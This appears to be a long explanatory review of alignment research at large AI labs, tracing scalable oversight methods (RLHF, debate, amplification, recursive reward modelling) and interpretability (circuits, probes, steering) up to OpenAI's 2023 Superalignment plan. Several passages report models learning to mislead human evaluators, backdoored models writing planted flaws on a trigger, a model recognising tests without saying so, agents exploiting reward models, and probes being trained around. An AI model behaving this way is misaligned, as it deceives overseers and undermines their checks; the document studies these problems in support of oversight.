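# Scalable alignment research at large AI labs and the place of interpretability in it

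## What oversight methods and interpretability are each for

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Much of it happens at the companies that build the largest models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their technical work has two main parts. Oversight methods judge what a model does, including the answers it gives, the code it writes and the actions it takes. Interpretability studies the computation inside the model that produces this behaviour. Both need researchers and computing power, which a lab has to divide between them.

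### Training, and where human feedback weakens

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the numbers until the network predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but developers have not yet trained it to be helpful or truthful. They do that in further stages, the best known of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's version. The model produces several responses to each prompt, and paid contractors rate them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the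 first model so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

All this relies on people usually being able to judge an answer faster than they could write a good one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains how the training signal fails when people can no longer judge the answers. Developers want correctness, $R^*$, but they can only collect the approval of people working under time limits, $R^{\text{human}}$, and training optimises an approximation of that approval, $R^{\text{train}}$. A wrong answer that looks right gets the same $R^{\text{train}}$ as a right one, so training can make a model more convincing without making it more correct.

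Wen and colleagues, most of them at universities and some at Anthropic, then measured this. They gave computer science and engineering students ten minutes per program to decide whether a model's solution to a coding problem was correct, and let them write and run their own tests. After RLHF, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tend to write but failed on harder inputs. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but not how strong the effect is in a large lab's own training. The model was small, and the training reward was only a stand-in for human judgement. It was based on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which correlated with the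 students' judgements about as well as those judgements correlated with each other.

More time and better information would help with some of this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a review of the method, classes evaluators' limited attention and partial view of the evidence as tractable problems, but people's poor evaluation of difficult work as a fundamental one. Its evidence includes a study in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries and another in which people overlooked security flaws introduced by coding assistants.

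### The basic terms

*Scalable oversight* covers methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise models on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided. In the Anthropic paper *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Usually, AI systems help with the judging, for instance when one model criticises another's answer or two models debate in front of a human judge. Google DeepMind calls this amplified oversight. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) aim for a signal as good as one from a person who understood all the reasons behind an output and had unlimited time to reflect on it. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) illustrate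 the difficulty with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a famous match. Even expert players did not at first realise how good the move was, so an overseer grading it on sight could easily have marked it down.

*Interpretability* is the study of a network's internal computation rather than its outputs. *Mechanistic* interpretability, its more ambitious branch, tries to reverse-engineer the network into understandable parts and their interactions. Researchers study the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Nobody can read these numbers directly, so many techniques assume that a recognisable concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, called a *feature*. Shah and colleagues consider this assumption fairly well supported but unproven.

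A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a sentence is false. *Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. In its simplest version, researchers average the activations separately over texts that contain a concept and texts that lack it, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference to the activations while the model processes a new prompt. Other tools, chiefly sparse autoencoders, search for many features at once without anyone naming them beforehand.

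*Chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. It is text that anyone with the transcript can read, though it can feel like a view of the model's inside. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, therefore groups it with *black-box* methods, which use only a model's text and actions. *White-box* methods also use the model's activations.

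### A program with a subtle flaw

A small example from McAleese and colleagues shows what each line of research can contribute. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. The model's function finds the file's full path and checks whether it starts with "/safedir". This check has two flaws that are easy to miss. The path of a neighbouring directory called /safedir_private starts with the same characters, and a link placed inside /safedir can lead to a file anywhere on the disk. Suppose this function sits in the middle of several thousand lines of code that a model wrote at once.

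An overseer can learn a good deal from the program alone. Running it on an obviously forbidden path won't expose the flaw, because the function correctly rejects that path. Somebody has to think of testing the path with the similar name. An AI critic helps here. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors in code, flagged this weakness. According to McAleese and colleagues, such critics caught substantially more of the deliberately inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone. OpenAI made these measurements itself, on its own contractors. An overseer who only has to decide whether to ship the program may need nothing further.

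The written reasoning can also give some evidence of how the flaw got there. If the model wrote that links would defeat the check and that a reviewer is unlikely to try them, the overseer has a serious finding. More often, the model will probably have written that checking the prefix is enough, or not mentioned the check. Then the overseer knows little beyond what the model wrote, since a chain of thought, as Shah and colleagues warn, can misrepresent the computation that led to the answer.

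The remaining question is whether the activations represented the check as defective when the model wrote it, or whether the flaw was a plain error. Shah and colleagues draw the same line between two kinds of risk. In a *mistake*, the system causes harm without knowing that its output will do so. In *misalignment*, it knowingly goes against the developer's intent, where "knowingly" is defined very broadly to include learned biases and harm done with no attempt at hiding. The two call for different remedies. Ordinary testing and more capable models reduce mistakes. If a model writes flaws that it represents as flaws, a clean test result is weak evidence, because the remaining flaws may be the ones the tests miss, and training on the flaws that reviewers catch may remove only the kinds they can catch.

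Published attempts to answer the question from a model's internals have partly succeeded on code. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data. For each of five open models, the probe scored the vulnerable version above its repair in 61–67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked for a written yes or no, the same models gave the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of cases, so the activations contained information that the written answers did not. The probe's advantage was smaller when the model reasoned first and was judged by the probabilities it then assigned to "yes" and "no", and it was statistically significant for only one of the five models. This is a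 workshop paper by a single author, and it studies the activations of a model reviewing code, so it doesn't show what the model that wrote the code represented.

*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) instead studies the model that writes the code. It uses probes on the model's state at the end of the prompt, before any code exists, to try to predict whether the code will be functional and secure. This comes closer to showing whether the model represents a particular flaw, but even good predictions would not settle that, because a probe could succeed by detecting only that the request is of a kind that usually goes wrong.

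Wen and colleagues tested a probing method on incorrect programs that ordinary RLHF had made convincing, and it did no better than chance. The same method had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at detecting deliberately planted flaws in a model trained to write bad code when it saw a trigger. The model may never have represented the convincing programs as wrong, or it may have done so but the probe had learned to recognise something peculiar to planted flaws. The result is consistent with either explanation. A probe only establishes a correlation. To show that a model *uses* a representation, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering along the direction the probe found and checking whether the code changes.

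### Where the two lines meet

Interpretability is most directly useful as an independent check on a model that oversight has trained. When a model stops producing behaviour that its overseer penalises, either it has improved or it has learned to misbehave in ways the overseer misses, and more of the same oversight cannot distinguish the two. Shah and colleagues therefore advise using different techniques for training and for assurance. Surveys often divide the field this way. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), for example, treats scalable oversight as part of training aligned systems and interpretability as part of gathering evidence about them afterwards.

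Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is an example. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn activations into an English description and another to rebuild the activations from that description. In the audit, some descriptions indicated that Claude was treating a situation as a test when its written reasoning did not mention this. An auditor relying on the transcript would have taken the good behaviour at face value. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their cases with other methods. Anthropic carried out both the audit and these checks itself.

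Interpretability can also give the overseer evidence during oversight. Shah and colleagues suggest marking the claims in a model's answer that it is least confident about, or letting each side in a debate use interpretability tools to argue that its opponent is misleading the judge. In the file-access example, a reviewer with ten minutes to check several thousand lines would look first at the passages a probe had flagged. The amplified-oversight target seems to require evidence of this kind, since it assumes that the overseer understands why the model produced its output.

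These two uses conflict. If the overseer's verdict feeds into training and depends on a probe, training rewards whatever the probe doesn't flag. The model may learn to write better code, or its activations may change so that the probe no longer detects the problem, which would leave the probe of little use for the final check. Shah and colleagues would therefore keep the tools meant for that check away from the judge used in training. They consider monitoring a deployed model less of a problem, as long as developers do not train on the results. A lab with only a few trustworthy tools has to choose which to use in training and which to reserve for the final check.

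AI systems can also do part of the interpretability work, which helps because a large model has far more features than people could inspect. Researchers can show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active, ask what they have in common, and score the explanation by whether a model can use it to predict the feature's activity on other texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI agents that had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and agents with the tool did better than those without. But somebody still has to decide whether to believe an agent's report, and Shah and colleagues judged in 2025 that automated explanations were often useful but not yet reliable. Once there are more explanations than people can check, interpretability becomes another task that needs scalable oversight.

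### What outsiders can see of the labs' work

How much effort each lab puts into either line is hard to establish, and each kind of public evidence has its own blind spots.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned 39% to improving human feedback and 24% to mechanistic interpretability. The first category includes ordinary RLHF as well as scalable oversight, so the figures do not directly compare scalable oversight with interpretability. A count of papers also does not measure staff or computing power, and it omits unpublished work, which Delaney and colleagues call a potentially significant limitation. They also point out that interpretability is relatively unproblematic to publish, while some work on defences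 is safer kept private, which could inflate interpretability's share.

Author lists sometimes show which of a lab's teams produced a paper. A note in the CriticGPT paper credits OpenAI's "superalignment scalable oversight team" and marks one author, Jan Leike, as having done the work while at OpenAI, which implies that he had left by the time the paper was published. The paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lists every author's affiliation as Anthropic, so readers cannot tell from it which teams worked together.

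Team posts and web pages are better sources on intentions. In a December 2026 post, Lindsey explains that the interpretability team has moved from a long-term programme of full understanding towards work that can affect safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that trains Claude's character and tests its behaviour. These statements are first-hand, but they are also what the lab has chosen to tell the public. A job advertisement shows only which skills a team wanted at a certain date, not whether anyone was hired or what they ended up doing.

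System cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, show which methods were used in an actual release. They mostly report the lab's own testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 does cite external testing to support its conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research, but readers learn little from such a mention unless the testers publish too. Labs also withhold material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment of several models, has a section on the scope of its redactions.

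Press reports can reveal departures, disputes and reorganisations that a lab would not announce, often citing unnamed sources. When they cover research, they mostly retell it. For example, The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* repeats a finding from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the internal descriptions indicated that the model recognised the test in more than 5% of cases, while the written reasoning showed almost no such recognition in most of them. The article makes the figure easier to find, but Anthropic remains its only source.

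*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Labs may not use them, or may use them without writing about it. In a case that comes close, OpenAI's critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that contractors had rated flawless, but the paper presents this as a research result, not a routine part of training.

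## 2016 to mid-2022: separate beginnings

The term *scalable oversight* comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents with machine learning systems. There it meant the problem of training a system to behave well using a few careful evaluations and many quick ones. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. Its designers want a result that would please a user who spent a few hours inspecting it, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. Training therefore relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on visible dirt may learn to hide the mess.

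Most of the remedies tried to make limited supervision go further. For example, in semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the robot sees its true reward in only a small share of episodes but has to do well in all of them. It must learn which easily observed signals predict the reward and when they stop predicting it. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with simple control tasks, revealing the reward in a random 10% of episodes, and checking whether the system learned almost as fast as it would if it saw the reward in every episode.

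All this assumes that a person with enough time would judge correctly. Bowman and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2022 definition, which is about supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. But the older problem of scarce human hours remained. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which compares the two definitions, reports no literature on scaling *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output.

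None of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was interpretability, although Chris Olah, who later led OpenAI's interpretability team, was joint first author with Dario Amodei. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote two of the three main oversight proposals of 2018, was also an author. Oversight and interpretability research therefore involved some of the same people from the start, but differed in their questions and in what counted as evidence.

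### A judge who cannot check the whole answer

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), from OpenAI, proposed a game for questions that a person cannot judge unaided. Two AI agents see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both improve by playing against each other, as AlphaZero did at Go. After training, an agent can answer without debating. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question.

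One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how this could work. Six of the numbers from 1 to 16 are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but an agent called Alice claims seven. The judge can add, and can tell whether a single small number is prime, but has no time to check the whole range. Alice must therefore say how many primes lie in each half. She gives four for 1–8, which is right, and three for 9–16, which is one too many. Her opponent Bob challenges 9–16. Alice claims one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16, and Bob challenges 13–16. She then claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges the last pair, so Alice has to name the prime. She names 15, which the judge knows is 3 × 5, and she loses.

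The judge has checked three sums and one number. Because the halves must add up to the total, a false total means that the claim about at least one half is also false, and Bob only has to point to it. If Alice had told the truth throughout, no challenge would have led to a false statement. A range of about a billion numbers takes only around thirty halvings. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, so debate shifts the hard work from the judge to the opponent, and a liar may get away with it if the opponent is weak.

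Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question $q$. Working alone, $H$ can solve the problems in the class P. If a model proposes a solution $x$ for $H$ to check, the reach extends to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. A debate adds an opponent's reply $y$:

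$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q, x, y)$$

Alice wins if she has an opening statement $x$ that survives every possible reply. With more rounds the formula gets longer, and if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy, not as a forecast of what trained models would do. The result also assumes that the honest side can simulate exponentially many steps. Later protocols address this assumption, including the one in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023).

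Most questions do not split into parts as neatly as a count of primes. In another example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument from a huge tree of possible ones, and has to rely on two strong opponents to find the decisive one.

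The only formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, because language models were still far too weak to debate. The judge was a small neural network that saw six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures. Much of the gain came from making the dishonest player commit to one false digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest player, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, and their advantage over it came from seeing more of the picture rather than reasoning better. Irving and colleagues tested human judges only informally,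 in a game about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog.

A further difficulty is that human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. The theory predicts good results only when judges' ability exceeds some threshold, and Irving and colleagues left open whether people reach it.

### Taking questions and judgements apart

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a person $H$ answers a hard question by putting easier subquestions to copies of a model $X$ and combining the answers. The model then learns to predict, in a single step, the answer of this combined system, called $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. At first $X$ answers at random and the person does all the work. Once $X$ has learned the simplest answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions,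 $X$ learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates what a very large team of copies of $H$ would have answered.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example of such a decomposition. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, one can ask what the country's population is, how many pineapples an average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage.

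Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. The results show that the training loop can be stable and efficient without an external measure of success. However, a hand-written algorithm took the place of the person, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments did not test whether people can break up real questions well enough.

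Leike and colleagues at DeepMind applied a similar idea to evaluation. They started from the reward modelling used in RLHF, which assumes that judging work is easier than producing it and that a system can learn accurately enough what users want. In *recursive* reward modelling, the user trains a first agent $A_1$ on tasks simple enough to judge directly. Each agent $A_{k-1}$ then helps the user judge the work of the next agent, $A_k$. For example, a user training a model to write fantasy novels would otherwise have to read every draft in full. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants with reward modelling too.

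The weak point is that somebody has to choose which aspects of the novel to check. If no assistant evaluates a given aspect, training may push it in any direction. Leike and colleagues also left open whether small errors by early agents grow into large mistakes further up the chain. Earlier experiments with Atari games gave reason to worry about reward models in general. When a reward model stopped receiving corrections, the agent trained against it learned to exploit it, and the predicted reward rose while the real game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues did not test the recursive step, and they warned readers not to treat their research direction as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

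The oversight work of 2018 consisted of arguments about what an ideal procedure could achieve, backed by small tests in which the researchers knew the right answers. Leike and colleagues already saw two uses for interpretability in this work. An assistant might help evaluate an agent by interpreting the agent's internals, and interpretability was one of five ways they listed to establish that a finished agent can be trusted. Neither use would be practical until researchers knew how to interpret a network.

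### Circuits in an image classifier

Olah's group at OpenAI studied what the parts of an already trained network compute. The network, InceptionV1, classifies photographs. It consists of layers of *neurons*, units that each compute one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents three claims as speculative: features are the basic units of a network; weights connect features into *circuits*, pieces of the network that people can read as small algorithms; and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

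Their most careful example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. Images that the researchers generated to excite such a neuron contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited it most. When they rotated one of these photographs, the neuron's response gradually weakened and the response of the neuron tuned to the next angle grew. The weights showed that, at each point along the curve, simpler detectors for the same direction excite the neuron, while detectors for the opposite direction inhibit it. The group then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand based on this explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. They did not claim that the explanation was complete. Many smaller weights remained unexplained, and the neurons might occasionally respond to something else.

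Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no obvious common property. Olah and colleagues called such neurons *polysemantic*. They are a serious problem for reading circuits, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. The group based its explanation on another circuit in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no corresponding car neuron, and the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The group named this *superposition* and suggested that it saves neurons. A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost so. Later layers can tell the car and dog features apart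 as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. This explanation of polysemantic neurons remained influential until critics challenged it in 2026.

Olah and colleagues offered only what they called anecdotal evidence that the same features recur across networks, mainly curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image classifiers. They took their standard of proof from natural science and preferred claims about a small circuit that an experiment could refute, such as a prediction of what will change if someone edits a particular weight. Other researchers wanted to score interpretability methods on benchmarks or test whether they help users. The focus on refutable claims made the individual findings unusually solid, but thousands of hours of such work had covered only part of one image model, and nobody had shown that the findings could be combined to explain a whole network's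 behaviour.

### The case for looking inside

In November 2019, a few months before *Zoom In*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* explained why such work might matter for safety (Hubinger, 2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The post is Hubinger's interpretation of Olah's views, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments and credited many of the ideas to colleagues.

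Olah ranked auditing highest among the uses of interpretability. Before releasing a system, developers could inspect what it had learned and start again if they found something dangerous. His team practised with an *auditing game*. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to find the alteration with interpretability tools alone, without looking at the network's errors. Olah's second use was design. Engineers who understood why their models worked could build them deliberately instead of by trial and error. They might also worry more about whatever they still did not understand.

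Olah also hoped that people could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself. He already saw that training a model against an interpretability tool risked teaching it only to look right when viewed through that tool. The most distant possibility was "microscope AI", in which people train a model to predict data and then study its internals to learn about the world, without letting it act. Olah doubted that this could compete with AI systems that act.

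Hubinger noted that even auditing would help only as long as the system was not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. It was also unclear whether the tools would work on stronger models. Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to understand than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He expected concepts inside models to become clearer up to about human-level performance and then increasingly alien. Hubinger suggested that a person assisted by AI, as in amplification, might still be able to understand models beyond that point. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a scheme in which the amplified overseer checks the model whenever it changes.

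In a later review under the 2019 post, Daniel Filan accepted most of the proposed uses but doubted that the method could deliver them. He expected that inspecting weights and neurons by hand would not scale to powerful systems. He considered image models whose concepts merely seemed close to human ones weak evidence, since researchers often did not know how the network constructed those concepts. He used Go as a test of microscope AI. Players had learned a great deal from the moves of superhuman programs, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one. He also wanted to know how often the auditors had won the auditing game.

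### Language models and a new company

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) then extended the circuits approach to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Transformers pass information between positions in a text through components called attention heads, which InceptionV1 does not have, so the group needed a new way of describing circuits. On its website for this research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic describes the aim as turning such models into "human-understandable computer programs". Anthropic also describes the framework there as having worked on small toy models, so that aim was still far off.

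Two more papers had appeared by June 2022. One argued that *induction heads* are the main mechanism by which language models learn from examples in their prompt. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. The other paper dealt with mixed neurons by changing the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation, after which a larger share of neurons seemed to match recognisable concepts. Training networks to mix their features less was one of two possible solutions named in *Zoom In*. The other was to leave the network unchanged and "unfold" its mixed neurons into pure features afterwards.

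Elhage and colleagues worked at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff including Amodei and Olah had founded earlier in 2021. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Olah for its podcast, introduced Anthropic as a new $100 million research company that wanted to develop safety techniques alongside larger models. Olah had worked at Google Brain and then led OpenAI's interpretability team, Clarity. Gabriel Goh, his co-author on *Zoom In*, also identified himself as a member of that team. There is less public information about which teams worked on oversight. The 2018 papers on debate and amplification list OpenAI as their authors' affiliation but name no team. The reward modelling paper doesn't name one either. Five of its six authors were DeepMind employees, and the sixth, David Krueger, was an intern there from the Montreal institute Mila.

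Few researchers from either original group co-wrote the 2021 framework paper. Amodei was its only author who had also co-written one of the three oversight papers of 2018, and Olah was the only one who had co-written *Zoom In*. Other oversight researchers moved between the older labs. Jan Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI, and by 2023 Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, was at Google DeepMind.

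## August 2022 to mid-2024: the first plans that combine oversight and interpretability

Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021 and kept working on recursive reward modelling there. In August 2022 he, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published *Our approach to alignment research*, an OpenAI plan that relied on this method. The plan had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other systems, and eventually training them to do alignment research.

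OpenAI was already using the first pillar in its products. It had trained GPT-3 with RLHF to make InstructGPT, and people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a pretrained model 100 times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. But RLHF only works if people can judge the answers, so OpenAI did not expect it to be enough for AGI.

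The second pillar addressed that limit. One model summarised whole books and wrote chapter summaries, so that a reviewer who hadn't read the book could check the result. Another answered factual questions and supplied quotes and links. A third criticised summaries, and people who saw its comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments also helped them find flaws in summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. Leike's 2018 paper had only described how assistants might help with evaluation, and these models were a test of that idea with a single level of assistance.

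OpenAI included the third pillar because it knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable models became, and thought finding one was probably very difficult. It wanted to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people could, and to hand over more and more of the work to it while people mostly reviewed the results. OpenAI again assumed that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. It also assumed that the system would need only human-level ability in the relevant fields, and that such a system would be easier to align than a more general or much smarter one.

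The plan discussed interpretability in its list of limitations rather than as a pillar. OpenAI admitted there that it was "currently underinvested" in robustness and interpretability research, and invited people to apply for jobs. Olah, who had led OpenAI's interpretability team, was at Anthropic by then. Another limitation was a problem for the third pillar, because the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless somebody had aligned it first.

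### Anthropic spreads its bets

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) started from uncertainty about how hard alignment would be. In an optimistic scenario, alignment requires little more than existing methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises answers according to a written list of principles. In an intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific work can prevent it. In a pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic's job would then be to collect evidence of this and persuade the world to stop.

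Anthropic matched its methods to these scenarios. If the problem was moderately easy, it expected to make a lot of progress by refining techniques like Constitutional AI. If it was moderately hard, mechanistic interpretability seemed the best option. Anthropic also thought scalable oversight might be the most promising way to *train* systems beyond human ability while keeping them safe. Its research on this included debate between AI systems, extensions of Constitutional AI, and tests written by models. Another line of research, process-oriented learning, would reward a model for using steps that people understand and approve of, whether or not they lead to the desired result.

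Anthropic based its case for interpretability on a scenario in which scalable oversight appears to succeed, producing a model that behaves well even on very hard tests, including "honeypots" that tempt it to misbehave when it seems safe to do so. The model might be aligned, in which case alignment was easy, or it might only be pretending to be, in which case the situation is about as bad as it could be. Anthropic considered it nearly impossible to tell the two apart with other methods and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It hoped eventually to review a model's internal algorithms much as a programmer reviews code.

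This is a good argument for wanting such a tool, but it doesn't show that one is likely, and Anthropic called the project "a big, risky bet". Its evidence that the project might succeed was the circuits in image models, similar findings in small language models, and the induction heads. Anthropic also promised to change direction if other work looked more promising, so the document is a better guide to its reasoning than to how much it later put into each line of research.

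Both kinds of research gave Anthropic a reason to build large models itself. Debate and Constitutional AI only work with capable models, and interpretability needs access to a model's internals, which paying to use a competitor's model does not provide. A company that sells large models has an obvious interest in this argument, although that doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

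OpenAI's 2022 plan was less diversified. Each part prepared for the next, and OpenAI placed its greatest hopes in the last part, automated alignment research. Within a year OpenAI had added interpretability to the plan while keeping that goal.

### The Superalignment plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team on 5 July. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The team's task was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI thought such systems might arrive before 2030 and admitted that it had no way to control them.

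The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research itself. With enough computing power, OpenAI could then run many copies and use them to align more capable successors. To align the first such researcher, the team planned three steps:

1. **Train it.** AI systems would help people evaluate tasks that are too difficult to judge unaided. The team would also study generalisation, that is, how a model extends what it learned from supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise.
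2. **Validate it.** Automated searches would look for problematic behaviour and, using interpretability, for problematic internals.
3. **Test the whole process.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

Leike explained the plan that month to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP. He expected the team to hand over types of task to models, rather than whole jobs. A model might first run experiments, then interpret the results, then suggest what to try next. Most of the benefit would come late, because if people still have to do 1% of the work, they can produce at most about a hundred times as much as before, and a thousand times if they only have to do 0.1%. OpenAI had tried GPT-4, its best model at the time, on useful alignment research tasks, but it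 was not good enough.

For the third step, Leike wanted misaligned models with harmless goals. For example, a model might try to get a person to say a certain catchphrase, or secretly run a Python command that does nothing. It would have to lie consistently to succeed, so researchers could measure how much help it needed to get past their checks. As in Olah's auditing game, the test was whether the team could recognise the flaw. The team would not try to repair these models.

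Leike planned to have a trusted set of alignment techniques after two years and to have mostly finished the automated researcher after three, leaving a year to use it on superintelligence. OpenAI would count the project as a success only if the evidence convinced the wider machine learning and safety community. Leike said that OpenAI would have to tell the public if the team missed its goal.

Filan asked what the automated researcher would have left to solve if people first had to align something that clever and creative. Leike expected the first version to do narrow tasks under close supervision and to help align the next version, which would take on harder problems. He had already raised another difficulty in a March 2022 post: day-to-day alignment research closely resembles other machine learning research, so a system that speeds up alignment might speed up AI progress even more. *Thoughts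 on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted the post and called his response to this difficulty confusing.

In 2023 Leike answered that many more people work on making AI capable than on aligning it, so the smaller field would gain more if both received the same amount of automated help. That is true if automation adds equal numbers of virtual researchers to each field. If it multiplies everyone's output by the same factor, alignment stays proportionally as far behind as before. A company also decides how many virtual researchers work on each problem, so Leike's answer depends partly on how OpenAI would divide its computing power.

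### The team and its computing power

Until 2022, OpenAI's alignment team had a practical group, which worked on the company's best current models, and a scalable group, which worked on problems that did not exist yet. After the success of ChatGPT, the practical work spread to other teams, and Leike estimated that it probably occupied more than a hundred people. The scalable group became Superalignment, which had about 20 members in July 2023. Leike expected it to have perhaps 30 by the end of the year.

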